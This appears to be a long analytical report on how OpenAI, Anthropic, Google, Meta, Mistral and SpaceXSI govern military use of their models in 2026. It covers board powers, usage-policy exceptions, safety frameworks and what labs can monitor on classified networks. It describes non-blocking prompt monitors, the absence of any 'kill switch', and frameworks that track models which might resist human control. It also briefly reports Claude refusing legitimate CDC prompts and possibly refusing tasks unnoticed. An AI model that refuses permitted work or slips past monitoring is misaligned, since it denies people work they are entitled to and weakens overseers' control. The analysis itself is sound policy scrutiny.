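OpenAI is the only one of the three companies whose overseers have openly used their strongest power. On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Altman returned within four days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

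The dismissal was reportedly due in part to safety concerns, according to Fortune, but an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust. For a defence contract, the reason matters less than the fact that the directors had clear legal authority and still lost, because the company could not function without its staff.

Employees at AI companies have often been warier of the Pentagon than their managers, so a board that dismissed a chief executive for signing a surveillance contract might have the support of much of the staff. Directors would need to know whether they had that support before voting, and they couldn't learn it from a charter.

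Independent overseers can also make decisions that financially hurt an owner who had no part in them. Fortune compares the old OpenAI with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board could not easily be removed by its parent company, Unilever. After Ben & Jerry's decided in 2021 to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, several American states together sold almost $1 billion of their pension funds' holdings in Unilever. An AI lab whose overseers refused a government contract would run a similar risk, and the offended government might also be a large customer.

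### Google without a trust or foundation

Alphabet is an ordinary Delaware corporation, not a public benefit corporation. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of Alphabet's Class B stock, which has ten votes per share and gives them a combined majority of the votes. They can elect and remove the whole board, whereas Anthropic's founders decide only three seats.

Google's limits on military use come from its AI Principles, which are management policy. The first version, in 2018, listed uses that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google deleted the list in February 2025 and did not need a stockholder vote or the consent of any outside body.

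Page and Brin gave up their executive posts at Alphabet in 2019 but stayed on the board. They are better placed than Anthropic's founders to overrule a chief executive, because they would not be overruling their own decisions. But nothing obliges them to try. They have no trust's purpose to follow or public-benefit mission to weigh, and they own a large part of Alphabet, whose revenue is at stake.

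### One contract at three companies

Suppose management at each company wants to sign a contract that allows all lawful uses. The company's overseers object because the law leaves too much room for domestic surveillance. The department wants an answer within a week.

Anthropic's management might not have to tell the trustees about a defence contract. The known requirements for advance notice cover transfers of models and shares, and a cloud contract probably involves neither. It is also unclear whether management would have to ask the board. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on questions such as whether to release a dangerous model, and such a requirement seems no more likely for a contract.

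If the directors hear of the contract, four of the seven can order management not to sign. The four elected by the trust could do this over the Amodeis' objections. If some of those four favour the contract, the trustees can replace them, but a week is very little time to find candidates who would vote differently. Once management has signed, a new board could still end the contract, but only as its terms allow. Meanwhile, the founders could ask employees to help them curb the trust.

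At OpenAI, directors who sit on both the foundation's board and the company's board would probably learn of the contract in their role at the company. They can reject it there by majority vote. If the company's board approves it, the foundation can replace that board, but many of those voting to do so would be undoing their own decision.

If the contract calls for a new model or a new version of an old one, the Safety and Security Committee can act faster by halting the release. It has fewer options if the department wants a model that the public already uses. It could still require stronger safety procedures, such as classifiers that block searches for named Americans, which might make the product less attractive to the department. It is uncertain whether the committee can refuse a customer outright, because its powers concern models and procedures rather than contracts.

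**Google.** Alphabet's board can ask to see the contract and can stop it by majority vote. If the board declines to stop it, only Page and Brin have the votes to replace the directors. Other stockholders can complain, submit a proposal for the next annual meeting or sell their shares, but none of these would stop management from signing next week. Google has no trustees or foundation for management to inform.

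At all three companies, an objector therefore has the best chance of stopping a contract through the board. Replacing directors takes longer than defence negotiations sometimes do. OpenAI and the department, for instance, added new surveillance language to their agreement within days of reaching it. A board that wants a say could pass a resolution requiring management to bring it any military contract that departs from the usage policy. This requires no charter change or stockholder vote. A later board could repeal the resolution just as easily, but while it was in force, directors would learn of such a contract before it was signed.

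### Did the overseers act in 2026?

There is no public evidence that Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation intervened in the negotiations with the Department of War in early 2026. They may have done so privately, since trustees can speak directly to a chief executive and directors can settle a disagreement without a public record.

Anthropic's management refused the department's terms, so trustees who agreed with the refusal had nothing to overrule. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether they would stop a contract that management wanted. They would also have had trouble overruling management. The trust did not appoint Narasimhan until April, according to an announcement reproduced by Popular AI, and it had chosen at most three of the six directors in February, going by loops's list. If the rule on ties was already in force, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote in an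 even split.

OpenAI's management signed a defence contract, a decision its overseers could have contested. Not For Private Gain asks about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and an answer would show whether the committee's members consider military use part of their job.

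## What do usage policies and safety frameworks forbid government customers to do?

Most customers have to accept a lab's usage policy, but a government can often negotiate exemptions from parts of it. Outsiders can therefore learn the starting terms from the published policy, but much less about the terms finally agreed. A safety framework bases a lab's precautions on a model's capabilities, regardless of who is buying it.

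### Six policies side by side

Anthropic's current policy and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect in November 2026. Google last changed its general rules, the *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), in December 2024. The French lab Mistral AI has used its *Usage Policy* (2025) since November 2025. Elon Musk's xAI now operates as SpaceXSI, and its current policy took effect in August (SpaceXSI, 2026). Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* covers a family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

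| Lab | Weapons | Surveillance | Exceptions for governments | Who amends it, and with what notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bans designing, making or operating weapons, including targeting software | Bans tracking people without their consent | By contract, if Anthropic judges the remaining safeguards adequate | Anthropic, which emails customers |
| OpenAI | Bans developing, buying or using weapons | Bans monitoring people's private information without their authorisation | Case by case; all national security work needs approval | OpenAI, which keeps a public changelog and offers a sign-up form for updates |
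| Google | No weapons clause; bans facilitating violence | Bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent | None specific to governments; a general one for substantial public benefit | Google; no notice promised |
| Meta (Llama 4) | Bans military and warfare uses, guns and illegal weapons | Bans espionage, and collecting private information without a legal right | On request to Meta | Meta; no notice promised |
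| SpaceXSI | Bans developing weapons of mass destruction; no general weapons clause | Bans espionage, stalking and violations of privacy | None specific to governments | SpaceXSI; no notice promised |
| Mistral | Bans content related to weapons development, military and warfare | No surveillance clause; bans content that invades privacy | None needed on the customer's own computers, where the policy does not apply | Mistral, which asks users to check the page often |

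Anthropic and OpenAI gave their customers a few weeks' warning of the autumn changes. OpenAI dated its revision 21 October, 30 days before it took effect. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded Anthropic's new text 22 days before it took effect. Anthropic promises an email when the policy changes and keeps old versions online.

Anthropic has the most detailed weapons ban, which covers designing and testing weapons, mounting them on drones, and writing software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". SpaceXSI has only a short ban on biological, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction, but it also tells users not to "critically harm" human life. Read literally, that rule would forbid any use in a lethal operation. The Department of War has still announced that it will add Grok, SpaceXSI's model, to its GenAI.mil service. The most likely explanation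 is that the company wrote the rule with private users rather than the military in mind.

Wording matters just as much in rules on surveillance. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* noted that OpenAI's earlier rule against "unauthorized monitoring of individuals" might allow monitoring that the law authorises. OpenAI's current policy requires authorisation from the people whose information it is, so legal authority alone is no longer enough for ordinary customers. Google and Anthropic also require consent. An intelligence agency almost never has its targets' consent, so its surveillance would breach all three policies unless the labs made exceptions.

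### How Anthropic's government exceptions work

Before granting an exception, Anthropic considers the agency's powers and oversight and whether its models suit the proposed work. Suitability depends on competence as much as ethics. For example, a model that often misunderstands a dialect is a poor choice for analysing intercepted calls in it. Anthropic has not published a list of the agencies granted exceptions. The exception clause covers "governmental customers", so a private arms manufacturer would not qualify on its own.

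The exceptions mainly loosen the ban on tracking people, to allow foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's permitted purposes include advance warning of possible military activity. For instance, an analyst could ask Claude to compare intercepted messages with shipping records and judge whether a foreign army was preparing to move. Without an exception, the same request could break the rule against monitoring communications.

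In the 2025 version of its exceptions page, Anthropic said that every other restriction stayed in place, including the bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, domestic surveillance, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons. An agency with an exception could therefore use Claude to work out where a missile battery was, but not to help aim a weapon at it. In practice, aiming can be the next step after locating the battery, and the same report may be used for both.

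Anthropic put the list of fixed bans on a help page, not in the Usage Policy. The policy allows contracts that "tailor use restrictions" to a government customer's mission and legal authorities, and it doesn't exempt any restriction from tailoring. Anthropic could therefore agree to loosen even the weapons ban without changing the policy, as long as it judged the remaining safeguards adequate. It may already have loosened some restrictions. AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026) says Anthropic tried to bar the US government from two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The public policy bans much more, including any help with designing an ordinary rifle.

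Anthropic and the department also conflict over battle management. Anthropic's policy gives "battlefield management" as an example of prohibited tracking, alongside facial recognition and predictive policing. To use Claude for the battle-management project in Hegseth's January memorandum, an agency would need a broader exception than the one for foreign intelligence.

The 2025 page also limited exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), a tier in Anthropic's safety framework for models that don't need its stronger protections against catastrophic misuse. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3 standard in May 2025. Read literally, the exception for intelligence agencies covered only Anthropic's less capable models, while Hegseth wanted the newest ones. A contract could set different terms.

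### OpenAI's approval process

OpenAI bans weapons work but lets chosen partners apply for exceptions. It considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments, and an approval may cover only that partner and that use. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* required approval for national security and intelligence uses, and the 2026 revision added law enforcement.

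Since July 2026, OpenAI has had written principles for these decisions, set out in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). Under them, the company will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, or uses that evade the law or oversight. The principles apply to its existing work with the Department of War. OpenAI says it drew them up with help from David Kris, a national security expert, and after listening sessions with staff.

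The principles allow more than the usage policy's weapons ban suggests. OpenAI does not rule out offensive military operations, arguing that the same capability can serve attack or defence. It does not rule out targeting either, though it promises "heightened scrutiny" of systems that automate much of the process. Human judgment is appropriate under the principles if people make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other constraints on the system. The principles do not require "a human decision on every discrete system action".

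The principles seem to permit a commander to send a drone to a ten-kilometre square for two hours to find and destroy radar vehicles without further human approval, provided the commander understood the system and set its limits with care. But when OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement in February, it listed "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" as one of its red lines. OpenAI calls the earlier restrictions "consistent with" the principles, and they are in the sense that a customer who follows the stricter rule also follows the looser one. However, a future customer without the February wording in its contract could ask for the looser rule. The principles are also close to the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, which likewise calls for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force.

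OpenAI defines mass domestic surveillance as "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring inside a country, which is about as open to interpretation as the wording of its Pentagon contract. OpenAI is much more specific in refusing to help a government retaliate against people for exercising their rights or disadvantage them based on inferred sensitive traits. In a June statement on Amnesty International's website, OpenAI (2026) listed mass domestic surveillance among severe forms of illegal activity. That classification gives little protection where large-scale analysis of citizens' data is legal.

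OpenAI expects its decisions to build up into a kind of "case law". It plans to share the precedents within the company, as far as law and secrecy allow, and to announce any resulting changes to its principles. Courts, by contrast, publish their reasons, and the losing side can appeal. Outsiders will not be able to tell from OpenAI's principles how it decided the drone case.

### Policies that stop at the customer's door

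Mistral has one of the strictest bans on military use, yet it is among the labs most permissive toward military customers. Its policy prohibits content related to "military and warfare", but only on Mistral's own platform. The ban does not apply to Mistral's open models or to models that run on a customer's or partner's computers. Armed forces usually want to run sensitive software on their own computers, so the exemption covers the customers the ban would affect most.

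Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told AFP in May 2026 that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business". He argued that a defence ministry has far more legitimacy than a supplier to decide what soldiers may do. He accepted responsibility for choosing customers, so Mistral makes its only decision before the sale. Defence accounts for 10 to 15% of the company's revenue, and its customers include the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg. The position is at least clear, and a ministry that buys from Mistral knows the company won't interfere later. But it protects no one if a customer that looked respectable at the time of the sale changes its conduct.

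Meta's published text is as strict as Mistral's. The Llama 4 policy bans use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". But in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites government agencies and their partners to write in if the policy currently prohibits what they want to do. Meta has welcomed the US military as a user since 2024, which a reader could not tell from the policy alone.

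### How the military bans went

Google's limits began with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme launched in 2017 to find people and objects in drone footage with machine learning. When Google's part in it became public in March 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter asking the company to leave "the business of war", and some resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract. A few days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. Even these limits, Google's strictest, did not rule out military customers, and Pichai said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

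Google dropped the pledge in less than seven years, publishing new principles in February 2025 without the list of excluded uses. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, pointed to global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to work together on AI that supports national security. The new principles still referred to international law and human rights, but it is harder to hold a company to those than to a list of things it won't build. AFP reported that by May 2026 DeepMind staff were protesting again, this time about sales to Israeli and American forces.

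OpenAI removed the ban on military use from its policy in January 2024 but still told users not to develop or use weapons. The old policy had prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare", and Mistral's current policy contains almost the same sentence. Sumability's *OpenAI Drops Ban on Using AI for National Security Purposes* reports that the company wanted to be able to discuss cybersecurity tools for protecting critical infrastructure, and other national security work that fitted its mission. That is a respectable reason, because a general ban on "military" use would have stopped OpenAI from helping an army defend a hospital's network.

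OpenAI was less candid in its own changelog. The entry for 10 January 2024 describes the revision as an effort "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance" and does not mention the armed forces. A customer who relied on the changelog would have missed the most important change of the year. OpenAI did better with the 2026 revision, whose entry refers directly to national security and law enforcement.

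Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced partnerships with Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and others. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Scale AI was adapting it for clearly military work, including planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Clegg argued that open models would become a worldwide standard whether or not America took part, and that an American standard would be better than a Chinese one.

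TechRadar pointed out that this was a significant departure from the Llama policy, and that researchers had found evidence of China already using Llama for defence. The Chinese case shows why usage policies are weak for open-weight models. Once someone has downloaded the weights, Meta can't cut off access and would have to sue. The ban mainly restrained those willing to follow it, including the American contractors that Meta's announcement exempted.

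Meta dropped the restrictions for a newer model, Muse Glimmer, which it released in August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Apache is a standard open-source licence that lets people use the software for any purpose, so any military can now use Muse Glimmer without asking Meta. Amanda Brock, head of the advocacy group OpenUK, called the licence "markedly different from Llama" (Saini, *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, 2026). Meta reportedly wanted to win developers back from Chinese rivals.

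### Limits that management can edit alone

Within about 13 months, the managements of OpenAI, Meta and Google each relaxed a limit on military use. The companies gave different reasons, but all three came to see national security work as worth supporting, and a published ban had become awkward. A policy that management can edit shows fairly well what a company wants to do this year, but it is much less reliable for predicting what the company will do once a large customer or a rival changes its incentives.

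Employees can provide some of the resistance that the rules don't. Google's employees had no formal power, but they got the company to make a weapons pledge in 2018. They could not get Google to keep it in 2025, perhaps because the arguments about China and competition from other labs had grown stronger, or because Google depended less on any one group of engineers.

A policy that is easy to edit is also easy to tighten. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025) added a section on malicious attacks on computers and networks after the company found people misusing its models for cybercrime. That change could not have waited for an annual meeting. The November 2026 revision has a long and specific weapons clause, even though Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to be vague. But customers have reason to dislike rules that a supplier can tighten at will. A commander who has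 built a planning system around a model does not want to learn by email that part of the work is now forbidden. This is one reason for both sides to fix the terms in a contract.

The texts also contain little about enforcement. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that all ten developers in a 2023 survey published their permitted and prohibited uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced these policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. Labs may have become more open since then. A company can weaken a rule by enforcing it less, which would not appear in a changelog.

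### Safety frameworks look at the model

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are safety frameworks, which are more formal documents than usage policies, but they address a different problem from setting lasting limits on military use.

Under its safety framework, each lab names capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe, tests whether a new model has them, and adds safeguards if it does. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracks three: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI's own improvement. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covers similar dangers, along with harmful manipulation and models that might resist human control. The safeguards protect the model against theft and make it harder for users to get dangerous help.

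Capability thresholds are poorly suited to bulk surveillance, because a model needs no extraordinary ability to sort messages. A capability test can't measure how many messages an agency will feed to the model, or why. The thresholds are also poorly suited to conventional weapons. A model that identifies tanks in photographs would not reach any of them, though an army could use it to kill thousands of people.

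The safety frameworks mention states mostly as adversaries. The versions of Anthropic's policy in force in 2025 included a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The threshold was meant to keep such models away from those governments. The policy had no equivalent threshold for what a friendly government might do with a model it had bought.

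When a lab takes account of who the customer is, it usually relaxes a safeguard. Anthropic's verification programmes let approved cybersecurity and life-science users get "adjusted safeguards". OpenAI has given several allied governments trusted access to models for cyber defence. It has also given selected American and allied partners expanded access to GPT-Rosalind for public health and biodefence. This makes sense, since people who defend a country against an engineered virus have to ask questions that a classifier would normally block. As a result, though, a government is likely to face weaker technical safeguards than a member of the public.

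### Models built for governments

Safety frameworks apply to models, so in principle they cover a version made for a government. Anthropic, for example, developed Claude Gov specifically for the intelligence community, according to Gizmodo. When Anthropic introduced these models in June 2025, it said that they had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. It also advertised that they refused less often when users gave them classified material. These claims are compatible because the tests check for catastrophic capabilities, and a model can pass them while being far less likely than the public version to refuse to analyse a surveillance target.

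Changes made to a model after its first tests are harder to deal with. Suppose a lab tests a model, finds it below every threshold and supplies it to an agency, which then trains it further on secret reports about foreign weapons. The new version may be able to provide information that the original couldn't. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a new assessment when a significant change in how a model is deployed makes the earlier one inapplicable, and further training on such material could count as such a change. But somebody with the right clearance would have to notice the change and tell the people who run the assessments.

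A classified network also weakens the frameworks' safeguards, many of which depend on the lab being able to watch for suspicious patterns, update its classifiers and suspend accounts. OpenAI acknowledges in its principles that in some sensitive settings its "visibility may appropriately be limited". In those settings, it would rely on the government's own overseers, with help from audit logs and other technical tools where the risk warrants them. Public reports about a model's risks also can't describe a secret deployment in detail, so outside reviewers may be assessing a different version from the one an agency uses.

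### Anthropic's 2026 revision

The frameworks have not been much more stable than usage policies. Anthropic's most important revision of 2026, version 3.0 in February, dropped the company's firm commitment to hold back a model, and to pause training if necessary, until it had the safeguards that the model's capabilities called for. Anthropic argued that if one careful lab stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. It replaced the commitment with a published safety plan and regular reports on the risks of its models.

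The texts do not support a link between Anthropic's February change to its safety framework and the agreement OpenAI signed with the Department of War only days later. The department wanted Anthropic to lift limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which were in contracts and the usage policy. The safety framework did not contain those limits before or after the change, so weakening it did not remove any limit the department wanted lifted.

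The revision does provide evidence that a lab may drop a central commitment under pressure. Anthropic had presented the commitment to pause as the core of its framework since 2023. Changing the framework required the board's approval and the trust's opinion, which is a stronger check than a usage policy has, but this didn't keep the commitment in place. Anthropic reasoned, much as Google and Meta had about military work, that holding back alone would do no good if somebody worse went ahead.

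### What the law leaves out

Legislators could make some of these voluntary limits mandatory, but the main AI laws in Europe and California largely don't cover military use. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems put on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the operator is a ministry or a private company. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act's drafters considered international law a better framework for weapons.

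Because the exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for military purposes, a system sold for both civilian and military purposes has to meet the Act's requirements, although the military use itself is exempt. If Mistral built a system only for the French army's headquarters, the Act would not apply to it, including the bans on practices such as social scoring. Any limits would have to come from French law, the contract or Mistral, and Mensch has made clear that Mistral does not want to set them.

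California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. No lab has accepted a notice rule this strict for its usage policy. The state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations of the law.

SB 53, however, is about catastrophic risk, which it defines by events such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Surveillance would not meet that definition however many people it affected. A strike planned with a model's help might cause enough deaths, but the definition excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. A developer can therefore comply with the law without considering what the Pentagon may lawfully do with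 its models.

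## Can a lab tell whether its limits are being kept?

A lab can act on a breach of its limits only if it learns of the breach, which depends largely on whose computers run the model. A lab can monitor customers' requests when the model runs in its own cloud, but it may not see any requests made to a copy on a classified military network.

### Four ways to supply a model

The table shows what a lab can usually do under each arrangement. The row on classified networks describes Anthropic's position at the Department of War.

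| Arrangement | Log use | Run its own filters | Update the model | Cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own cloud service | Yes | Yes, in real time | Yes, at any time | Yes, one account at a time |
| Government cloud run by another firm | Only as far as the cloud company shares its records | Only if the contract provides for it | By supplying a new version | Through the cloud company |
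| Classified network, through a contractor | No | No | By supplying a new version, which the customer tests first | No, but it can withhold the next version |
| Openly released weights | No | No | By releasing a new version, which users can ignore | No |

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes step in, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) in Anthropic's lawsuit over its exclusion from government work.

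When another firm runs the cloud, the lab tends to hear about it when its model refuses an agency's request, but not when the model does work that the contract forbids, because only the refusal gives anyone a reason to complain. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Once Anthropic found out, it worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

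With open weights, a lab has to learn of misuse from outsiders, such as the researchers who found China using Llama.

### Inside a classified network

Anthropic partnered with the data company Palantir and with Amazon Web Services in November 2024, according to Open's *AI, Arms & the First Amendment*. The Department of War has used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025.

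Anthropic trains a model and hands it to the department or to a main contractor. The cloud providers and the department then test it on prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of people and a baseline model. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not supervise the tests. After approval, the model stays as it was delivered. To change it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which goes through the same tests.

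Once the model is in use, Anthropic can't read the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a small monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Someone in the government or at the contractor can presumably read the scores, so the data for an audit may exist. Lin called the usage policy for this work "a purely contractual limit".

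The policy had also become much looser than the public one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, two uses that Anthropic could not detect.

Anthropic had a strong motive to stress how little it could see after deployment. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, had warned in a March memorandum that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Eric Hamilton, a government lawyer, told a hearing that Anthropic might "manipulate the software", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*. Anthropic answered in an April court filing that it had no visibility and no "kill switch" after deployment,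 according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

The government had strong reason to disprove Anthropic's account, but it produced no evidence of a backdoor, and by August, Lin wrote, it had backed away from the claim that one existed. The account is therefore fairly reliable. But to show that it couldn't sabotage the armed forces, Anthropic also had to show that it couldn't police their use of its models. Other terms are possible, since OpenAI says it runs its own safeguards on the department's classified systems.

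### Venezuela

The evidence that American forces used Claude in Venezuela in January 2026 is thin. *When the court said Orwellian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Foreign Policy magazine for the claims that they used it through Palantir and that an incident with an Anthropic employee followed.

Court records describe a similar incident without naming a country. Michael declared that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation when speaking to a company that supplies the department with support software. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a D.C. Circuit ruling that upheld one of the government's exclusion orders, Judge Gregory Katsas mentioned a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. These are probably accounts of the same episode, but no official source has confirmed that it concerned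 Venezuela. It is also unclear whether the executive doubted that Claude was reliable enough or that the operation was right. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use, and Michael identified no action by Anthropic to stop it.

Anthropic would have had less need to ask a contractor if it could have read the logs. Michael's memorandum listed the question among the signs of Anthropic's "hostile posture". A supplier that can't read the logs and gets into trouble for asking has very few other ways to find out whether its limits are being kept.

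### Iran and the school in Minab

Reports of Claude's use in the war on Iran are much firmer. The war began on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Two sources told CBS News that the US military had used Claude in the attack and was still using it. The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran*, which republished a Washington Post report, reported that Claude was used within Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven draws on satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence to suggest and rank targets, and American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

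The Washington Examiner credited Claude with making that pace possible. But the Post's sources were describing Maven as a whole, which combines much other software and data, so we can infer little about Claude's share of the work from the number of targets. The Pentagon did not explain how it was using Claude. It later confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in Iran and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

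One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to press reports cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*).

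His answer is believable given how the department had deployed Claude. Nobody has established publicly whether Claude handled any material about the school. It could have repeated an old label from a database, ranked the site as a target, or had nothing to do with the strike. The public also doesn't know what the person who approved the strike saw, or how long they spent on it.

Anthropic's contract might not have helped even if the company had seen complete logs. Its ban covered weapons that act without a human decision, and an officer who approved a target too quickly because the software's output seemed certain would still have made a decision. The logs could therefore show both that Claude contributed to the deaths and that the department kept to the contract.

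### How Microsoft found out

Microsoft has gone further than Anthropic in acting on a suspected breach by a military customer. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in bulk on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft, whose terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, hired the law firm Covington & Burling to help investigate.

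In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence for parts of the report. The evidence concerned the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft cut off particular storage and AI subscriptions but kept supplying Israel with other services, including cybersecurity.

Microsoft ran the data centres, so it could shut off service, which Anthropic could not do. But it didn't discover the problem by itself, and its investigators relied on journalists to tell them where to look. An earlier review, which Microsoft described in May, had found no evidence that Israel's military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Because the company had promised not to read customers' content, investigators in the second review worked from business records such as accounts, internal documents and messages.

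Microsoft's cut-off did not destroy the archive, because the customer could take its data elsewhere. The Guardian's sources said that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre soon after the August article.

### Six months to remove Claude

A lab that can't monitor a customer might still influence it if the customer badly needs the product. The Pentagon's removal of Claude gives some idea of how much the Pentagon needed it.

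On 5 March the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, by 1 September. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start replacing the tools in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Some parts of the armed forces could be quicker. By 20 March, Marine Corps Colonel Arlon Smith had told Janes that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven.

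In mid-June the department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). On 10 September, nine days after the original deadline and while courts were still considering whether the removal was legal, Michael said the move was about 90% complete and that he expected it to finish that month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, took that figure to refer to classified work. The June announcement covered AI workflows generally, so the two percentages don't show a steady rate of progress.

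Accounts of when Claude left Maven don't quite match. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". In early October a BBC report, carried in Spanish as Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), said Maven had only just moved from Claude to other models. Both could be right if the BBC was describing the end of the whole migration, but the date is still uncertain, and Anthropic could not settle it because it could not see the system.

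Michael admitted that it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model". He also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster, though he was unlikely to tell reporters that the replacements were worse. One official told Vincent that a task that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account. But the official attributed the difference to features missing from GenAI.mil, where users couldn't build agents or connect the model to their email, rather than to the models that had replaced Claude.

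Anthropic did not try to exploit the dependence. Its chief executive promised to help with a smooth transition if the department chose another supplier (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). A week later Anthropic offered its models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the transition took. Even if it had wanted to, Anthropic could not have switched off the deployed models.

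The lab's real leverage was its ability to withhold the next model. A deployed model doesn't improve, and Hegseth wanted the newest, so a supplier that stopped delivering would soon leave the department with an outdated product. The department responded by buying from several labs at once, which gives the next lab that refuses less leverage.

### Limits that nobody outside can check

On a sceptical reading, a limit is only a promise by the customer if the lab can't observe whether it is kept. Anthropic could end a contract or sue over a breach, but it would need evidence, and the evidence would be classified. The platform companies that agreed to its usage policy are better placed to notice a breach, but they earn money from the department and would risk that income by reporting one.

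The best evidence against this reading is the department's own behaviour. Its officials spent months trying to remove the two remaining limits, which they had little reason to do if they thought they could ignore them. Michael complained that Anthropic had wanted officials to phone for permission, in real time, before making an exception to one of its limits, which is a worry for people who expect to follow the rules. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the department in court, similarly argued in Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, that a supplier's control over lawful military uses creates "operational uncertainty". It would do so only if commanders took that control seriously.

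There are other explanations. Hegseth objected in principle to any supplier having "veto power" over the armed forces, whether or not the supplier could use it. Officials may also have worried more about the model than the contract, because Claude can refuse a task without anyone at Anthropic knowing.

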